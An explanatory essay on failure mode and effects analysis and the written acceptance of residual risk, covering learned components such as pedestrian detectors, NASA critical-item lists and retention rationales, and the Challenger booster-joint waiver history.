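# Listing the failure modes of learned AI components and writing down why the remaining risk is accepted

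## What is listed, what is accepted, and how a learned component differs

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a machine part by part before it goes into service, write down the ways each part can fail, and trace each failure upward to the people and equipment it could affect. Reliability engineers developed the method for military systems in the mid-twentieth century, and it has since spread to aviation, spaceflight, car making and health care.

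Some of the weaknesses on the list will be impossible or too expensive to remove, and the machine will fly or drive with them. The engineers must write down why each of these is acceptable, and someone with the authority to accept the risk signs the explanation. Engineers developed this practice for parts such as valves, relays and seals. Manufacturers now build systems in which some parts learn their behaviour from data, and it is much less clear what a list of failures for such a part should contain, or what a signature accepting the risk would mean.

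### The vocabulary, with one valve

For example, a chemical reactor might have a cooling jacket fed with water through a valve. The valve is the *item*, the thing under analysis. Its *function* is to open when the reactor gets too hot, but one day it sticks closed.

Sticking closed is the *failure mode*, the way in which the item fails to do its job. The *cause* is whatever made it stick, perhaps corrosion on the stem or grit in the seat. The *effect* is what happens as a result. People don't always distinguish the three in ordinary speech ("the valve corroded"), but they call for different remedies. Better steel addresses only corrosion, while a second valve in parallel protects the reactor whatever made the first one stick.

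The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard for the method, divides effects into three levels. For the stuck valve, the local effect is that no water flows through it, the effect at the next level up is that the jacket stops cooling, and the end effect is that the reactor overheats and may burst. *Severity* is a judgement of the worst that could happen as a result of the failure. The standard's four severity categories range from Category IV, a nuisance that leads to unscheduled repair, to Category I, a failure that may kill someone or destroy the whole system, which includes a burst reactor. If nothing else can cool the reactor, the valve is also a *single failure point*, an item whose failure alone can cause loss of life, vehicle or mission.

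A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, here an overheating reactor with people nearby. If the same valve sticks closed on a workbench, it has failed, but there is no hazard. *Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is, and *residual risk* is what remains after all the controls are in place. Residual risk never reaches zero. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by an expert committee convened by the US academies of science, engineering and medicine, states that "there is no perfect safety". The committee considers a system safe when its risk is below a *tolerable* level, which depends on the setting. For example, the tolerable risk for the same aeroplane differs between commercial and military service.

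### From the list to the signature

The order of decisions in the 1980 standard is still a good guide. The contractor who builds the system lists the potential failure modes, works out their effects and assigns each mode a severity category. The analysts then record how an operator would notice the failure and what could compensate for it. They also propose changes that would eliminate the failure or control the risk, starting with Categories I and II. For the valve, the changes might be a second cooling line, a temperature alarm and a regular inspection of the stem.

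Under the Department of Defense standard, the contractor must carry out every recommended action unless the file contains a "documented rationale for no action". Serious failure modes that remain in the design go on a critical-item list, each with a reason for not eliminating it. NASA calls this reason the *retention rationale*; the general term is *acceptance rationale*. Analysts must also give a reason for any item they leave out of the study.

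If the contractor cannot bring a Category I or II failure mode down to a level that the purchasing authority accepts, it must submit alternative controls and recommendations to that authority. The designers know the weakness best but will seldom be near the reactor themselves, so a named person must make and sign the decision on behalf of those who will.

The steps are to list the failures, rank them, remove or control those that can be controlled, write down why the rest are acceptable, and sign. Each step depends on the one before it, so nobody ranks, controls or signs for a failure that was never listed, even though the machine still has it.

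A newer standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, is intended to address part of that problem. It covers *functional insufficiencies*, which are limits of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop. Engineers first test the system in known hazardous situations, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet an unknown situation that leads to hazardous behaviour. If the residual risk is small enough, they record it as acceptable. If not, they change the function and repeat the process. The final document therefore accepts an estimated amount of risk from things that are not on the list, which the analysis of the stuck valve did not have to do.

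### What training changes

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In the most common kind of training, engineers collect many examples labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "pedestrian". The component is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors on the examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies committee points out that even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct answers on new images after deployment.

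Engineers therefore measure the error rate on images that they kept out of training. The process that Borg and colleagues followed uses three data sets: one for development, one for internal testing, and one for final verification, which must not have influenced the training in any way. The measured error rate is reliable, provided that the road looks like the test set.

The valve's data sheet might have stated that the valve opens within two seconds at a given temperature, and an inspector could check this. A learned component has no such sheet for its detailed behaviour. The National Academies committee describes the training examples as the specification, and an incomplete one, since nobody can collect every possible input. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, asks, "what is the specification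 for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules can supply part of it. If a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, for example, a simple check can reject some false detections. But people do not define "pedestrian" by a full set of rules either; they rely on examples too. The missing specification is therefore hard to blame on careless engineering, because engineers often most want a learned component for tasks that nobody could have specified.

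Salay and colleagues name four properties of learned components that trouble a safety assessor.

The first is *non-transparency*. A technician can take the valve apart and find the grit, but a neural network's knowledge is stored in its weights, which people have great difficulty reading. An assessor therefore struggles to gain confidence that the network works as intended. More powerful models are typically less transparent. Researchers have put much effort into the problem since 2017, but the National Academies committee still found it impossible to look inside a large network and check for gaps and errors.

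A learned component also has a *standing error rate*. Unlike a valve, which opens if it is in good order, a learned component in good order is still wrong some of the time, so the designer has to assume that it will fail periodically. The measured error rate is an estimate with only a statistical guarantee. Even a perfect estimate would describe an average over infinitely many inputs, and a particular car encounters a finite number of them and may do worse than that average.

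A learned component can also fail because of its *dependence on training data*. The training set covers only some of the inputs that the component will meet, and may not be representative of the rest. The network can also rely on incidental details, as in the National Academies committee's example of a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Collecting a representative sample does not close the gaps in coverage, because dangerous situations are often rare and a representative sample of ordinary driving will contain few of them.

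*Instability* is the fourth property, and perhaps the most awkward for a signed acceptance. Training can settle on any of many solutions, so training again on the same data may produce a different network. Two networks can behave alike but differ widely inside, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A plant can keep most of its analysis when it replaces a valve with another of the same part number, but a team that retrains a network has a new component, even if the name stays the same. To address incomplete data, the National Academies committee recommends that systems in open environments collect the novelties they encounter and retrain on them, but each retraining reopens the question of exactly what the signer accepted.

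Salay and colleagues also argue that a learned component has only one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input.

### How safety-critical industries see the problem

The 2025 committee studied learned components in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and largely left out chatbots. Its report describes the technology as of the end of 2024. Its main technical finding is that current learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems. The statistics behind their training give little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that the components will work equally well in every condition they meet.

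The best image classifier the National Academies committee cites gets 97.0 percent of its answers right on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The committee compares this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts wrong answers per photograph for a single component, while the second is a target for a system, usually stated per hour of operation. The accuracy figure also comes from a 2019 paper. But even a classifier with a tenth of the errors would miss the baseline by a factor of three million. The difference in units doesn't change the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods alone will not close the gap. The rest of the system has to compensate, for instance with radar that still works when the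 camera fails, or with a component that reports its own uncertainty so that the car can slow down.

The committee also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers hardly talk to each other. Machine-learning researchers do not generally use FMEA or write formal specifications. Safety engineers work under standards that require interpretable and traceable components, which are hard to build with machine learning. Many in the safety-critical community are sceptical of machine learning, and some safety standards forbid certain uses of it.

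Meanwhile the cars are on the road. The same committee calls machine learning ["an indispensable technology in the automotive industry"](S8) already.

The National Academies committee thus describes parts that manufacturers need but that do not meet the standards. Someone is already accepting the residual risk of these parts, whether or not the reason is written down.

### A pedestrian detector

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) examines in detail a car that drives itself through a town and has to stop when someone is using a pedestrian crossing. A camera above the rear-view mirror delivers 30 images a second. A learned component, the detector, draws a box around each pedestrian in each image. Detectors of this kind commonly attach a class label and a confidence score to every box.

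The detector affects the brake only indirectly. Its boxes go to another component, which ignores any change that lasts a single frame. Suppose this component is a tracker that links the boxes from successive images into one moving person and sends its output to a brake controller.

The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Here it is UK roads in daylight, in variable weather. Gauerhof and colleagues also assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Outside the domain, the car must revert to a fail-safe mode or hand over to a driver. A narrow domain shortens the list of failures only if the car can detect when it has left the domain. The National Academies committee warns that this check may itself rely on error-prone learned perception.

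Within the domain, the detector must find pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. It must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and it should miss a person in no more than one frame in five. The 50-metre distance is based on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and braking comfortably on a damp road, losing about 20 kilometres an hour each second. Stopping takes three seconds and about 25 metres, which leaves roughly another 25 metres, or a second and a half, for everything that has to happen before braking begins.

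The detector's allowed miss rate of one frame in five is far higher than one error in a billion. At 30 frames a second, the detector may miss the same person six times a second and still meet its requirement. This is tolerable because the tracker makes an isolated miss harmless, but consecutive misses do harm. Misses tend to be consecutive because whatever hid a person in one frame is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later. Five in a row would therefore occur more often than the roughly once in 3,000 runs of five frames expected if misses were independent.

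Errors that vary from frame to frame can also cause harm. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies committee, the perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed braking.

The terms used for the valve fit the detector fairly well. The item is the detector, and its function is to box every pedestrian near the crossing. One failure mode is a missing box, and a cause might be too few training images of people in dark coats in the rain. The local effect is an image with a person in it and no box. At the next level, the tracker loses the person or never starts tracking her, and the end effect is that the car does not brake. The hazard is a car approaching an occupied crossing at speed, and the severity is Category I. However,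 the engineers cannot point to a physical fault like the grit in the valve, because nothing in the detector has broken, and nobody can tell from its weights which pedestrians it will miss.

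## How failure mode and effects analysis works

An FMEA is a worksheet with one row for each failure mode. If the failure modes are also ranked by severity and probability, it becomes a *failure mode, effects and criticality analysis* (FMECA). Engineers have used the worksheet for more than half a century, and its basic columns have changed little.

### Where the method came from

Most accounts trace FMEA to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure from 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts that date but notes that authors disagree about the year and the inventor. The Reliability Analysis Center, a US defence information centre, says in its guide *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) that NASA developed the method for its space programme.

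The cover of the military standard MIL-STD-1629A is dated 24 November 1980 and lists the two standards it replaced, one from 1974 for ships and another from 1977. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), a review of recent research, is therefore wrong to place the standard in the 1960s. The cover does not list the 1949 procedure, but it lists only documents that the standard directly replaced, and the shared number 1629 suggests that the standard descends from that procedure. The right starting date is probably 1949, though the evidence for it comes from later accounts.

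The history of FMEA is better documented from the 1960s onward. NASA issued a procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966, and SAE International published a method for civil aviation, *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, in 1967. Barsalou found that both Ford and Toyota were using FMEA before 1977, the year in which some authors say Ford created it. The Department of Defense withdrew its standard in August 1998 without naming a successor, but engineers still use the worksheet from that standard.

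### The worksheet

Before filling in any rows, the analysts define what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense requires them to state this as a performance measure with allowable limits, such as a two-second limit on the cooling valve's opening time. The analysts also draw a block diagram showing which items depend on which, so they can trace a failure upward.

The table below follows the columns of the 1980 standard, with an illustrative row for the valve.

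| Column | What the analyst writes | Entry for the cooling valve |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | A code that links the row to the block diagram | 3.2.1 |
| Item | The part or function under analysis | Cooling-water valve |
| Function | What the item has to do | Open when the reactor gets too hot |
| Failure mode and causes | How the item fails, with every probable cause | Sticks closed; corrosion on the stem or grit in the seat |
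| Operational mode | What the system is doing at the time | Reactor running at full temperature |
| Local effect | What happens at the item | No water flows through the valve |
| Next higher effect | What happens one level up | The jacket stops cooling |
| End effect | What happens to the whole system | The reactor overheats and may burst |
| Detection method | How an operator would notice | No sign until the temperature gauge rises |
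| Compensating provisions | What would limit the effect | None |
| Severity | The worst potential consequence | Category I |
| Remarks | Recommendations and special notes | Single failure point; add a second cooling line or justify keeping the design |

The failure-mode column takes the most thought, and the standard supplies seven prompts for it. Applied to the valve, the first six give these modes: opening too early, failing to open, opening and shutting erratically, staying open too long, closing in the middle of cooling, and opening only partway. Each mode gets its own row because the effects differ. For example, a valve that stays open may only waste water and spoil a batch. The seventh prompt covers any other failure peculiar to the item, and the analyst can rely only on experience and imagination to answer it.

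The same event can be a failure mode, a cause or an effect, depending on the level of the analysis. Younus and colleagues reproduce an example row from a car-industry handbook, which analyzes part of the electric motor that raises a window. The part is the commutation system, which switches current between the motor's coils. Its failure mode is that it intermittently connects the wrong coils. The cause is a bent brush card, the part that holds the brush springs in place, and the effect is that the motor turns too slowly and too weakly. In a separate row for the brush card, bending would be the failure mode. An analyst can therefore start with small parts and use their failures as causes in the rows for larger assemblies.

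Engineers use this part-by-part version, the *hardware* approach, for a *design FMEA* once they have drawings and a parts list. Earlier in a project, they may know only what the system has to do, so they can use a *functional FMEA* instead. Its item column holds a function such as "remove heat from the reactor", and the failure modes are ways the system can fail to perform it: no cooling, too little cooling, or cooling at the wrong time. The analysis can begin before anyone has decided to use a valve, when changing the design is still cheap. A complex project often combines the two approaches, with functional rows for the unfinished parts.

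A *process FMEA* examines how people and machines make the product. The item column holds a manufacturing step, such as fitting the valve's seal, and the failure mode is a way of doing that step wrong, such as fitting a seal of the wrong size. The effects may appear later on the production line or in the customer's plant. Detection here means catching the mistake before the valve leaves the factory, with controls such as a gauge on the assembly bench or a final leak test.

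In the car industry, the worksheet is the product of a longer procedure. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), from the German car industry association VDA, divides a design FMEA into seven steps. The team plans the scope, breaks the system into elements and assigns functions to each element. It then attaches failures to the functions and links them into chains of cause and effect. In the last three steps, it rates the risks, decides on improvements and documents the results. A supplement called FMEA-MSR, for "monitoring and system response", covers the car in use. The team also rates how often a fault occurs in use and how well the car can detect it and respond.

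### Ranking the rows

A large system produces thousands of rows, and engineers cannot work on all of them at once. The Department of Defense's ranking method gives each failure mode a *criticality number*:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's overall failure rate, and t is its operating time. The *failure mode ratio*, α, is the fraction of the part's failures that occur in this mode. The factor β is the probability that the failure mode, if it occurs, causes the loss named in its severity category.

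Suppose a valve fails on average twice per million hours, it sticks closed in 30 percent of those failures, and half of the times it sticks closed, the reactor bursts. For a 10-hour run, the criticality number is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 10 = 0.000003, or three in a million.

The analysts then add up the numbers for all of an item's failure modes in the same severity category. In the standard's worked example, an electronic part has a base failure rate of 0.1 per million hours. Adjustments for application, environment and quality multiply this by 72, to 7.2 per million hours. The environment alone accounts for a factor of 40. Two Category II failure modes have ratios of 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.5 for both. Over one hour they contribute 1.08 and 0.72 expected losses per million, a total of 1.80. This total excludes the other half of the part's failures, which fall in Category IV.

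The criticality number is less exact than it looks, because the analyst chooses β by judgement and the standard's range for a "probable loss" runs from 0.1 to 1. Two analysts who agree that a loss is probable can still choose values that differ by almost a factor of ten. The Department of Defense therefore treats criticality numbers as a guide to relative priority.

When analysts have no failure rates, they assign each failure mode to one of five probability levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". They then plot it on a *criticality matrix*, with severity along one axis and probability along the other. The Reliability Analysis Center criticises the standard's definitions of these levels because each level is a share of the item's overall probability of failure, which an analyst without failure rates does not know. It advises treating the levels as a reference and adapting them to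 each project.

Car makers long used a simpler score, the *risk priority number* (RPN). A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), then multiplies the three ratings. A high detection rating means that the existing checks will probably miss the problem.

Multiplying the ratings can put failures in the wrong order. A brake fault that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might be rated 10, 2 and 2. A faulty seat heater that is a moderate nuisance, occurs now and then and sometimes escapes the tests might be rated 4, 4 and 4. The brake fault scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and the seat heater scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so a team working down the list would fix the seat heater first.

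The ratings are positions on a scale, but multiplying them treats them as measured quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not two and a half times worse in any sense that would justify the multiplication. A failure that kills someone can therefore get a low score if its occurrence and detection ratings are low. Very different failures can also get the same score, because the thousand possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products. One disputed rating can change the order. If the team gives the seat heater a detection rating of 2, its score falls to 32 and the brake fault moves ahead.

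The criticality number is less vulnerable to this because its factors are rates, probabilities and times, which analysts can meaningfully multiply. Severity is not one of the factors, so a frequent nuisance can have a larger number than a rare fatal failure. The matrix puts the two in different severity columns, which keeps the difference visible.

In 2019 the VDA and a US industry body, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with an *action priority*. The team still gives three ratings, but looks up their combination in a table to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection, whereas the RPN weighted all three equally. It also removes the temptation to set a cut-off score and lower one rating by a point to get below it.

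Even with a table, a potentially fatal failure can receive a low priority if the team rates it as rare and easy to detect. The ratings are also still judgements, and the handbook has improved how teams combine them without making them more reliable.

### Why the list is manageable for hardware

The worksheet for a machine built from physical parts may be very long, but it comes to an end, partly because the machine has a finite parts list. The Reliability Analysis Center tells analysts doing a hardware FMEA to start with a parts list and schematics, and to record an identification number for each part. A reviewer can then check the worksheet against the parts list for missing parts.

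Each part also has a few known ways to fail. The Center gives figures for a common type of transistor, a small electronic switch or amplifier. In 57 percent of recorded failures, too much current leaks between two of its terminals. In 34 percent, it breaks down at too low a voltage. In the remaining 9 percent, an open circuit stops current from flowing through it.

The analyst does not have to trace every physical fault behind these modes, which is a large part of why the worksheet stays short. A cracked chip inside the transistor may cause the open circuit, but so may other defects, and the effect is the same.

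The three percentages add up to 100 because they are shares of the transistor failures *observed* so far, under the conditions in which people used the parts and recorded the results. The list may therefore omit other possible failures. For a part that manufacturers have made in huge numbers for decades, the difference between observed and possible failures is probably small. Younus and colleagues point out that identifying the modes and causes becomes speculative for a new technology with no failure history.

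The third advantage is that handbooks and databases give failure rates for standard parts, and manufacturers can add their own test results. If the transistor fails 0.12345 times per million hours and 9 percent of those failures are open circuits, its open-circuit rate is about 0.011 per million hours. The Department of Defense prefers tests of the actual equipment under its conditions of use, but accepts handbook figures or data from similar items when such tests are not available.

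The analyst normally assumes that only one thing has failed and that everything else works, which keeps the analysis much shorter. A machine with 1,000 parts and three failure modes per part needs 3,000 rows. Examining every pair of failures in different parts would take about 4.5 million rows, and every triple would take billions.

The Department of Defense makes exceptions where the single-failure rule would be dangerous. If a failure would go unnoticed, the analyst must look for a second one that could combine with it to cause a catastrophe. For example, a valve that has stuck closed while the reactor is cold looks just like a working valve that has not yet needed to open. When the item is a safety or backup device, the analyst must also assume that the emergency it is meant for is happening, because a broken fire extinguisher has no effect unless there is a fire.

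The 1980 standard excludes software. Software does not corrode or have handbook failure rates, and its parts do not fail independently the way valves do. Engineers have nevertheless adapted the worksheet to software, and later to learned components. The VDA advises teams to analyse a program's functions and logic for faults, such as a faulty transition between states, rather than analyse individual lines of code.

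### What the worksheet misses

Even with its exceptions, the single-failure rule leaves out many combinations of failures. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads slightly low and the valve opens slightly slowly. Each fault might be rated as a minor Category IV failure on its own row, but together they could let the reactor overheat. Younus and colleagues report that FMEA often misses such unexpected interactions, especially between components designed by different teams.

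Harm can also occur when nothing has failed. If two reactors draw water from the same main, both valves might open as designed on a hot day and leave too little pressure for either reactor. The analysis has no row for this case because each row starts with a failure. The pedestrian detector can also cause harm without failing.

The VDA, one of the two bodies that produced the 2019 handbook, acknowledges that an FMEA "does not guarantee the completeness of the risk analysis". The team can analyse only the functions and states it knows about at the time. The VDA considers this limitation especially serious for software, where complex changes of state can produce behaviour that nobody specified.

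Other methods cover some of these gaps, and the VDA's guide describes fifteen in all. A *fault tree* begins with an unwanted event, such as a burst reactor, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. It handles the slow valve and the inaccurate thermometer well, but only after someone has named the unwanted event. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow or signal. Considering "less water" would lead the team to the shared main even though no part has broken. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts list the system's commands and ask when it would be dangerous to give each one, withhold it, mistime it or stop it too soon. STPA can therefore find ways a system could cause harm even when all its parts work, though the team's model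 of how the system is controlled limits the quality of the analysis. FMEA remains the most direct way to check what each part can do wrong, so engineers often use it with one of the others.

Even a thorough FMEA can also fail to improve the design. According to the foreword to the 1980 standard, probably the greatest criticism of the method is its limited use in improving designs, which happens because analyses arrive late or analysts work in isolation from the designers. The Department of Defense therefore prefers a less detailed analysis that is ready in time for a decision to a more detailed one that arrives afterward. Younus and colleagues find that companies still often treat the worksheet as a compliance exercise and do not update it as the design changes.

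Part of the reason is the labour involved, and researchers have begun to hand some of it to large language models, AI systems that generate text. A review by Younus and colleagues describes one study in which ChatGPT broke products such as electric scooters and car seats into parts and listed their failure modes, including some valid ones that the human analysts had missed. A second project, which used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini, reported gains in speed and accuracy over conventional methods. However, the models' scores for severity, occurrence and detection were inconsistent. The review prefers that the model draft the failure modes and that human experts check them and set the priorities. The GPT models named here are now several generations old, and current ones may rate more consistently, but few public FMEA data sets exist for checking this. The new failure modes are evidence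 that the human lists were incomplete, but the longer lists may still have gaps. The inconsistent ratings matter because the ranking depends heavily on them. If a model gave the seat heater a detection rating of 4 on one run and 2 on the next, the seat heater would move from above the brake fault to below it.

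## Critical-item lists and the written case for keeping a known weakness

NASA copies the most serious rows of an FMEA onto a critical-item list (CIL), and the Space Shuttle flew with one from its first mission in 1981. After NASA lost orbiters in 1986 and 2003, investigators and reporters examined much of the paperwork, so outsiders can see what the engineers wrote, who signed it and what happened afterwards.

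### How a row becomes a critical item

*Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Instructions and Ground Rules* (Traves, 1986) reviews the rules that NASA and Rockwell, the orbiter's main contractor, used to sort Shuttle failures into categories. The category depends on what could be lost in a failure and on whether anything backs up the failed part. An R in the category name stands for redundancy.

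| Category | What the failure could cost | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle | None |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, if every backup fails too | One or more |
| 2 | Loss of the mission | None |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, if every backup fails too | One or more |
| 3 | Anything less serious | Any number |

Items in categories 1 and 2 go straight onto the list, but redundant items get two ratings. The *functional* rating assumes the item and all its backups fail, while the *hardware* rating assumes only the item itself fails. Suppose a spacecraft has three oxygen pumps, any one of which can keep the crew alive. Losing all three would be fatal but losing one would make no difference, so each pump is a 1R/3 item.

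A 1R/3 item stays off the list if it passes three *redundancy screens*. Under screen A, technicians must be able to check each backup on the ground between flights. Under screen B, the crew must be able to notice in flight that they have lost a backup. Under screen C, no single credible event, such as an explosion or contamination, may destroy all the redundant parts. An item that fails any screen goes on the list, because a backup that nobody can check, or that fails along with the part it protects, may not work when it is needed.

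Traves found the wording of the screens too lenient. An item could pass screen A if it was "capable of checkout", even if nobody checked it. A loss could count as detectable under screen B even if the crew would notice it too late to act. Rockwell also told its analysts to disregard fire when they applied screen C. Two years later, Hinsdale (1988) still found in *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Assessment Final Report* that analysts had to guess what the wording of screens A and C meant.

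NASA's general policy is to design out single failure points. According to its 1995 guide for engineers, *Identification, Control, and Management of Critical Items Lists*, one may stay only if special conditions such as technology, operations or cost prevent its removal. Cost is a broad exception, so the retention rationale, the written case for keeping the failure point, matters a lot.

A typical rationale has five parts. The design part describes the features and safety margins that make the failure unlikely. The test part describes the tests that would reveal the failure's causes, and the inspection part describes how engineers look for those causes during manufacture and assembly. The failure history part covers earlier failures and what the engineers did about them. The operational use part covers anything the crew can do, such as following a flight rule or an emergency procedure.

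The guide requires these measures to "ensure that the critical item of hardware will not fail" in the listed way. This is odd, because an item that was certain not to fail would have little reason to be on the list. The requirement also encourages the writer to argue that the item won't fail instead of estimating how likely the failure is. NASA does suggest adding a probabilistic risk assessment, which produces such an estimate, but as a way to *strengthen* the rationale.

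Even when the rationale for keeping a weakness is good, the design still breaks the rules. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) quotes a Shuttle requirement from June 1977 that flight systems be at least *fail-safe*, meaning that the crew can still end the mission successfully after a system failure. The rule exempts primary structure, heat protection and pressure vessels. Any other single failure point needs a waiver. NASA's *Identification, Control, and Management of GSE Critical Items* (1996), a guide for ground support equipment, describes how to get one. Project management first accepts the risk on the basis of the item's sheet, and the sheet then goes to the Program Requirements Control Board with a request to waive the fail-safe rule.

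### One sheet from a Shuttle booster

Sheet 10-05-02-10R/01 of *Critical Items List* (Hamilton, 2002) devotes 14 pages to one failure mode of the joint between a solid rocket booster's nozzle and the rear section of its casing. Bolts hold the joint together, and a rubber sealing ring, the primary *O-ring*, keeps the hot gas in. A hundred of the bolts sit in holes between this ring and a secondary O-ring, so each of those holes has its own small seal.

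The failure mode is a leak past the primary O-ring and any one bolt-hole seal. Hot gas would then erode the bolt hole and escape through it. The booster would lose pressure and eject its nozzle, causing the loss of the crew and vehicle. The category is 1R because the bolt-hole seals come under pressure only if the O-ring fails, and should then hold. The O-ring and bolt-hole seals pass screens A and C but fail screen B, because the crew could not detect the loss of pressure.

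Hamilton lists eleven causes, lettered A to K, including a faulty splice in the ring, dirt on a sealing surface, damage in transport, ageing, fungus and badly tightened bolts. The design part of the rationale has 65 numbered entries, and a separate part lists the tests and inspections. Both parts are marked with the letters of the causes they address, so a reviewer can pick any cause and look up what the engineers did about it, as in these three examples.

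| Cause | From the design part | From the tests and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| A: faulty splice | The adhesive has the same physical and chemical properties as the ring | No more than five splices; a tensile strength test |
| H: ageing | Studies found that the rubber still sealed after five years | Storage life of the ring and the grease |
| K: badly tightened bolts | Correct tightening keeps the joint from opening by 0.004 inch or more | Torque and turning angle of the bolts |

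The detail is impressive, but parts of the sheet are thin. Under failure history, Hamilton only refers the reader to a database of problem reports. The entry for operational use is "N/A", presumably because a crew can do nothing about a leaking booster. Many design entries give a dimension or material only as "per engineering", so a reviewer would need the drawings to judge them. The sheet also contains no estimate of how likely the leak is.

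McGough (2002), in *Critical Items List*, covers another joint on the same type of motor, where a safety device attaches to the igniter. The sheet is from two months later and has the same sentence about the database and the same "N/A". However, McGough lists temperature effects among the causes. Hamilton's nozzle sheet does not, though it requires a temperature check on the joint before launch, listed under the material properties of the seals. The list of causes depended partly on who wrote it, even though the form was fixed and the joints were similar.

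The first page lists Hamilton as the analyst. K. G. Sanofsky approved the sheet for reliability engineering and B. H. Prescott for engineering, both on 10 April 2002. The sheet replaced a version from July 2000, and a change number in the margin marks the revised entry.

### The European version

ECSS's *Critical-item control* (2008) is the equivalent standard for European space projects. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations. Its process has four steps, which it divides into eleven tasks:

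1. Define the requirements. The supplier decides what counts as critical on this project, who is responsible and how to rank the items.
2. Identify and classify the critical items.
3. Decide and act. The supplier ranks the items, chooses control measures, sets criteria for success and checks whether the measures meet them.
4. Communicate and close out. The supplier reviews the items periodically and finally submits the list to the next level of management for acceptance.

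The ECSS list is more like a task list, with a due date and an open or closed status for each entry. If a control measure does not meet its criteria, the supplier must try again or ask higher management to decide. A retention rationale comes only near the end, at the acceptance review, and only for items the customer has agreed not to redesign. The sample form has spaces for signatures from product assurance, engineering and the project manager.

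"Critical" is also a broader term in Europe. It can cover a part with a long delivery time or an export restriction, as well as one that could destroy the spacecraft. The checklist includes software that is very complex, or that nobody can observe after installation or modify in operation. Any item whose performance is difficult to demonstrate may also qualify, which would include most learned components.

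ECSS requires the supplier to reassess a critical item after any test anomaly, operating anomaly or incident that affects it. The standard contains no evidence of how faithfully projects do this, but the history of the Shuttle's booster joints shows why the requirement matters.

### The Challenger waiver

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the booster problem to the joints between sections of the casing. Each of these *field joints* had two O-rings, and the secondary ring was meant to seal the joint if the primary ring failed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract.

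In a 1977 pressure test, the metal around the rings bent apart instead of together, which loosened the seal. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos objecting to the design, which his branch chief signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979. The first had gone unanswered for a year when the second was sent, and the Commission found no reply to the second.

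On 24 November 1980, NASA put the joint on the critical-item list as category 1R, the category for critical parts with a backup. But according to the entry itself, once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme's manager at the time of the inquiry, told the Commission that he would call the joint described there category 1. Further tests in May 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring could not be relied on, and NASA changed the joint to category 1 the following winter.

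| Date | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1982 | Howard McIntosh, Thiokol engineer | Wrote the rationale for flying with one working O-ring |
| 17 December 1982 | Marshall | Changed the category from 1R to 1 |
| Late 1982 | Maurice Parker, Thiokol reliability engineer | Signed the form that began the approvals |
| 21 January 1983 | Marshall's configuration board, with booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy in the chair | Approved the change |
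| By March 1983 | Glynn Lunney, Shuttle programme manager | Approved the change and requested a waiver |
| 28 March 1983 | L. Michael Weeks, associate administrator at headquarters | Approved the waiver |

The Commission reproduced the signed forms, including Parker's reclassification form and the Marshall board's approval. They show that several levels of management saw the change. They also show that Lunney approved it after a telephone conversation with Mulloy, without convening the Program Requirements Control Board. Weeks signed less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

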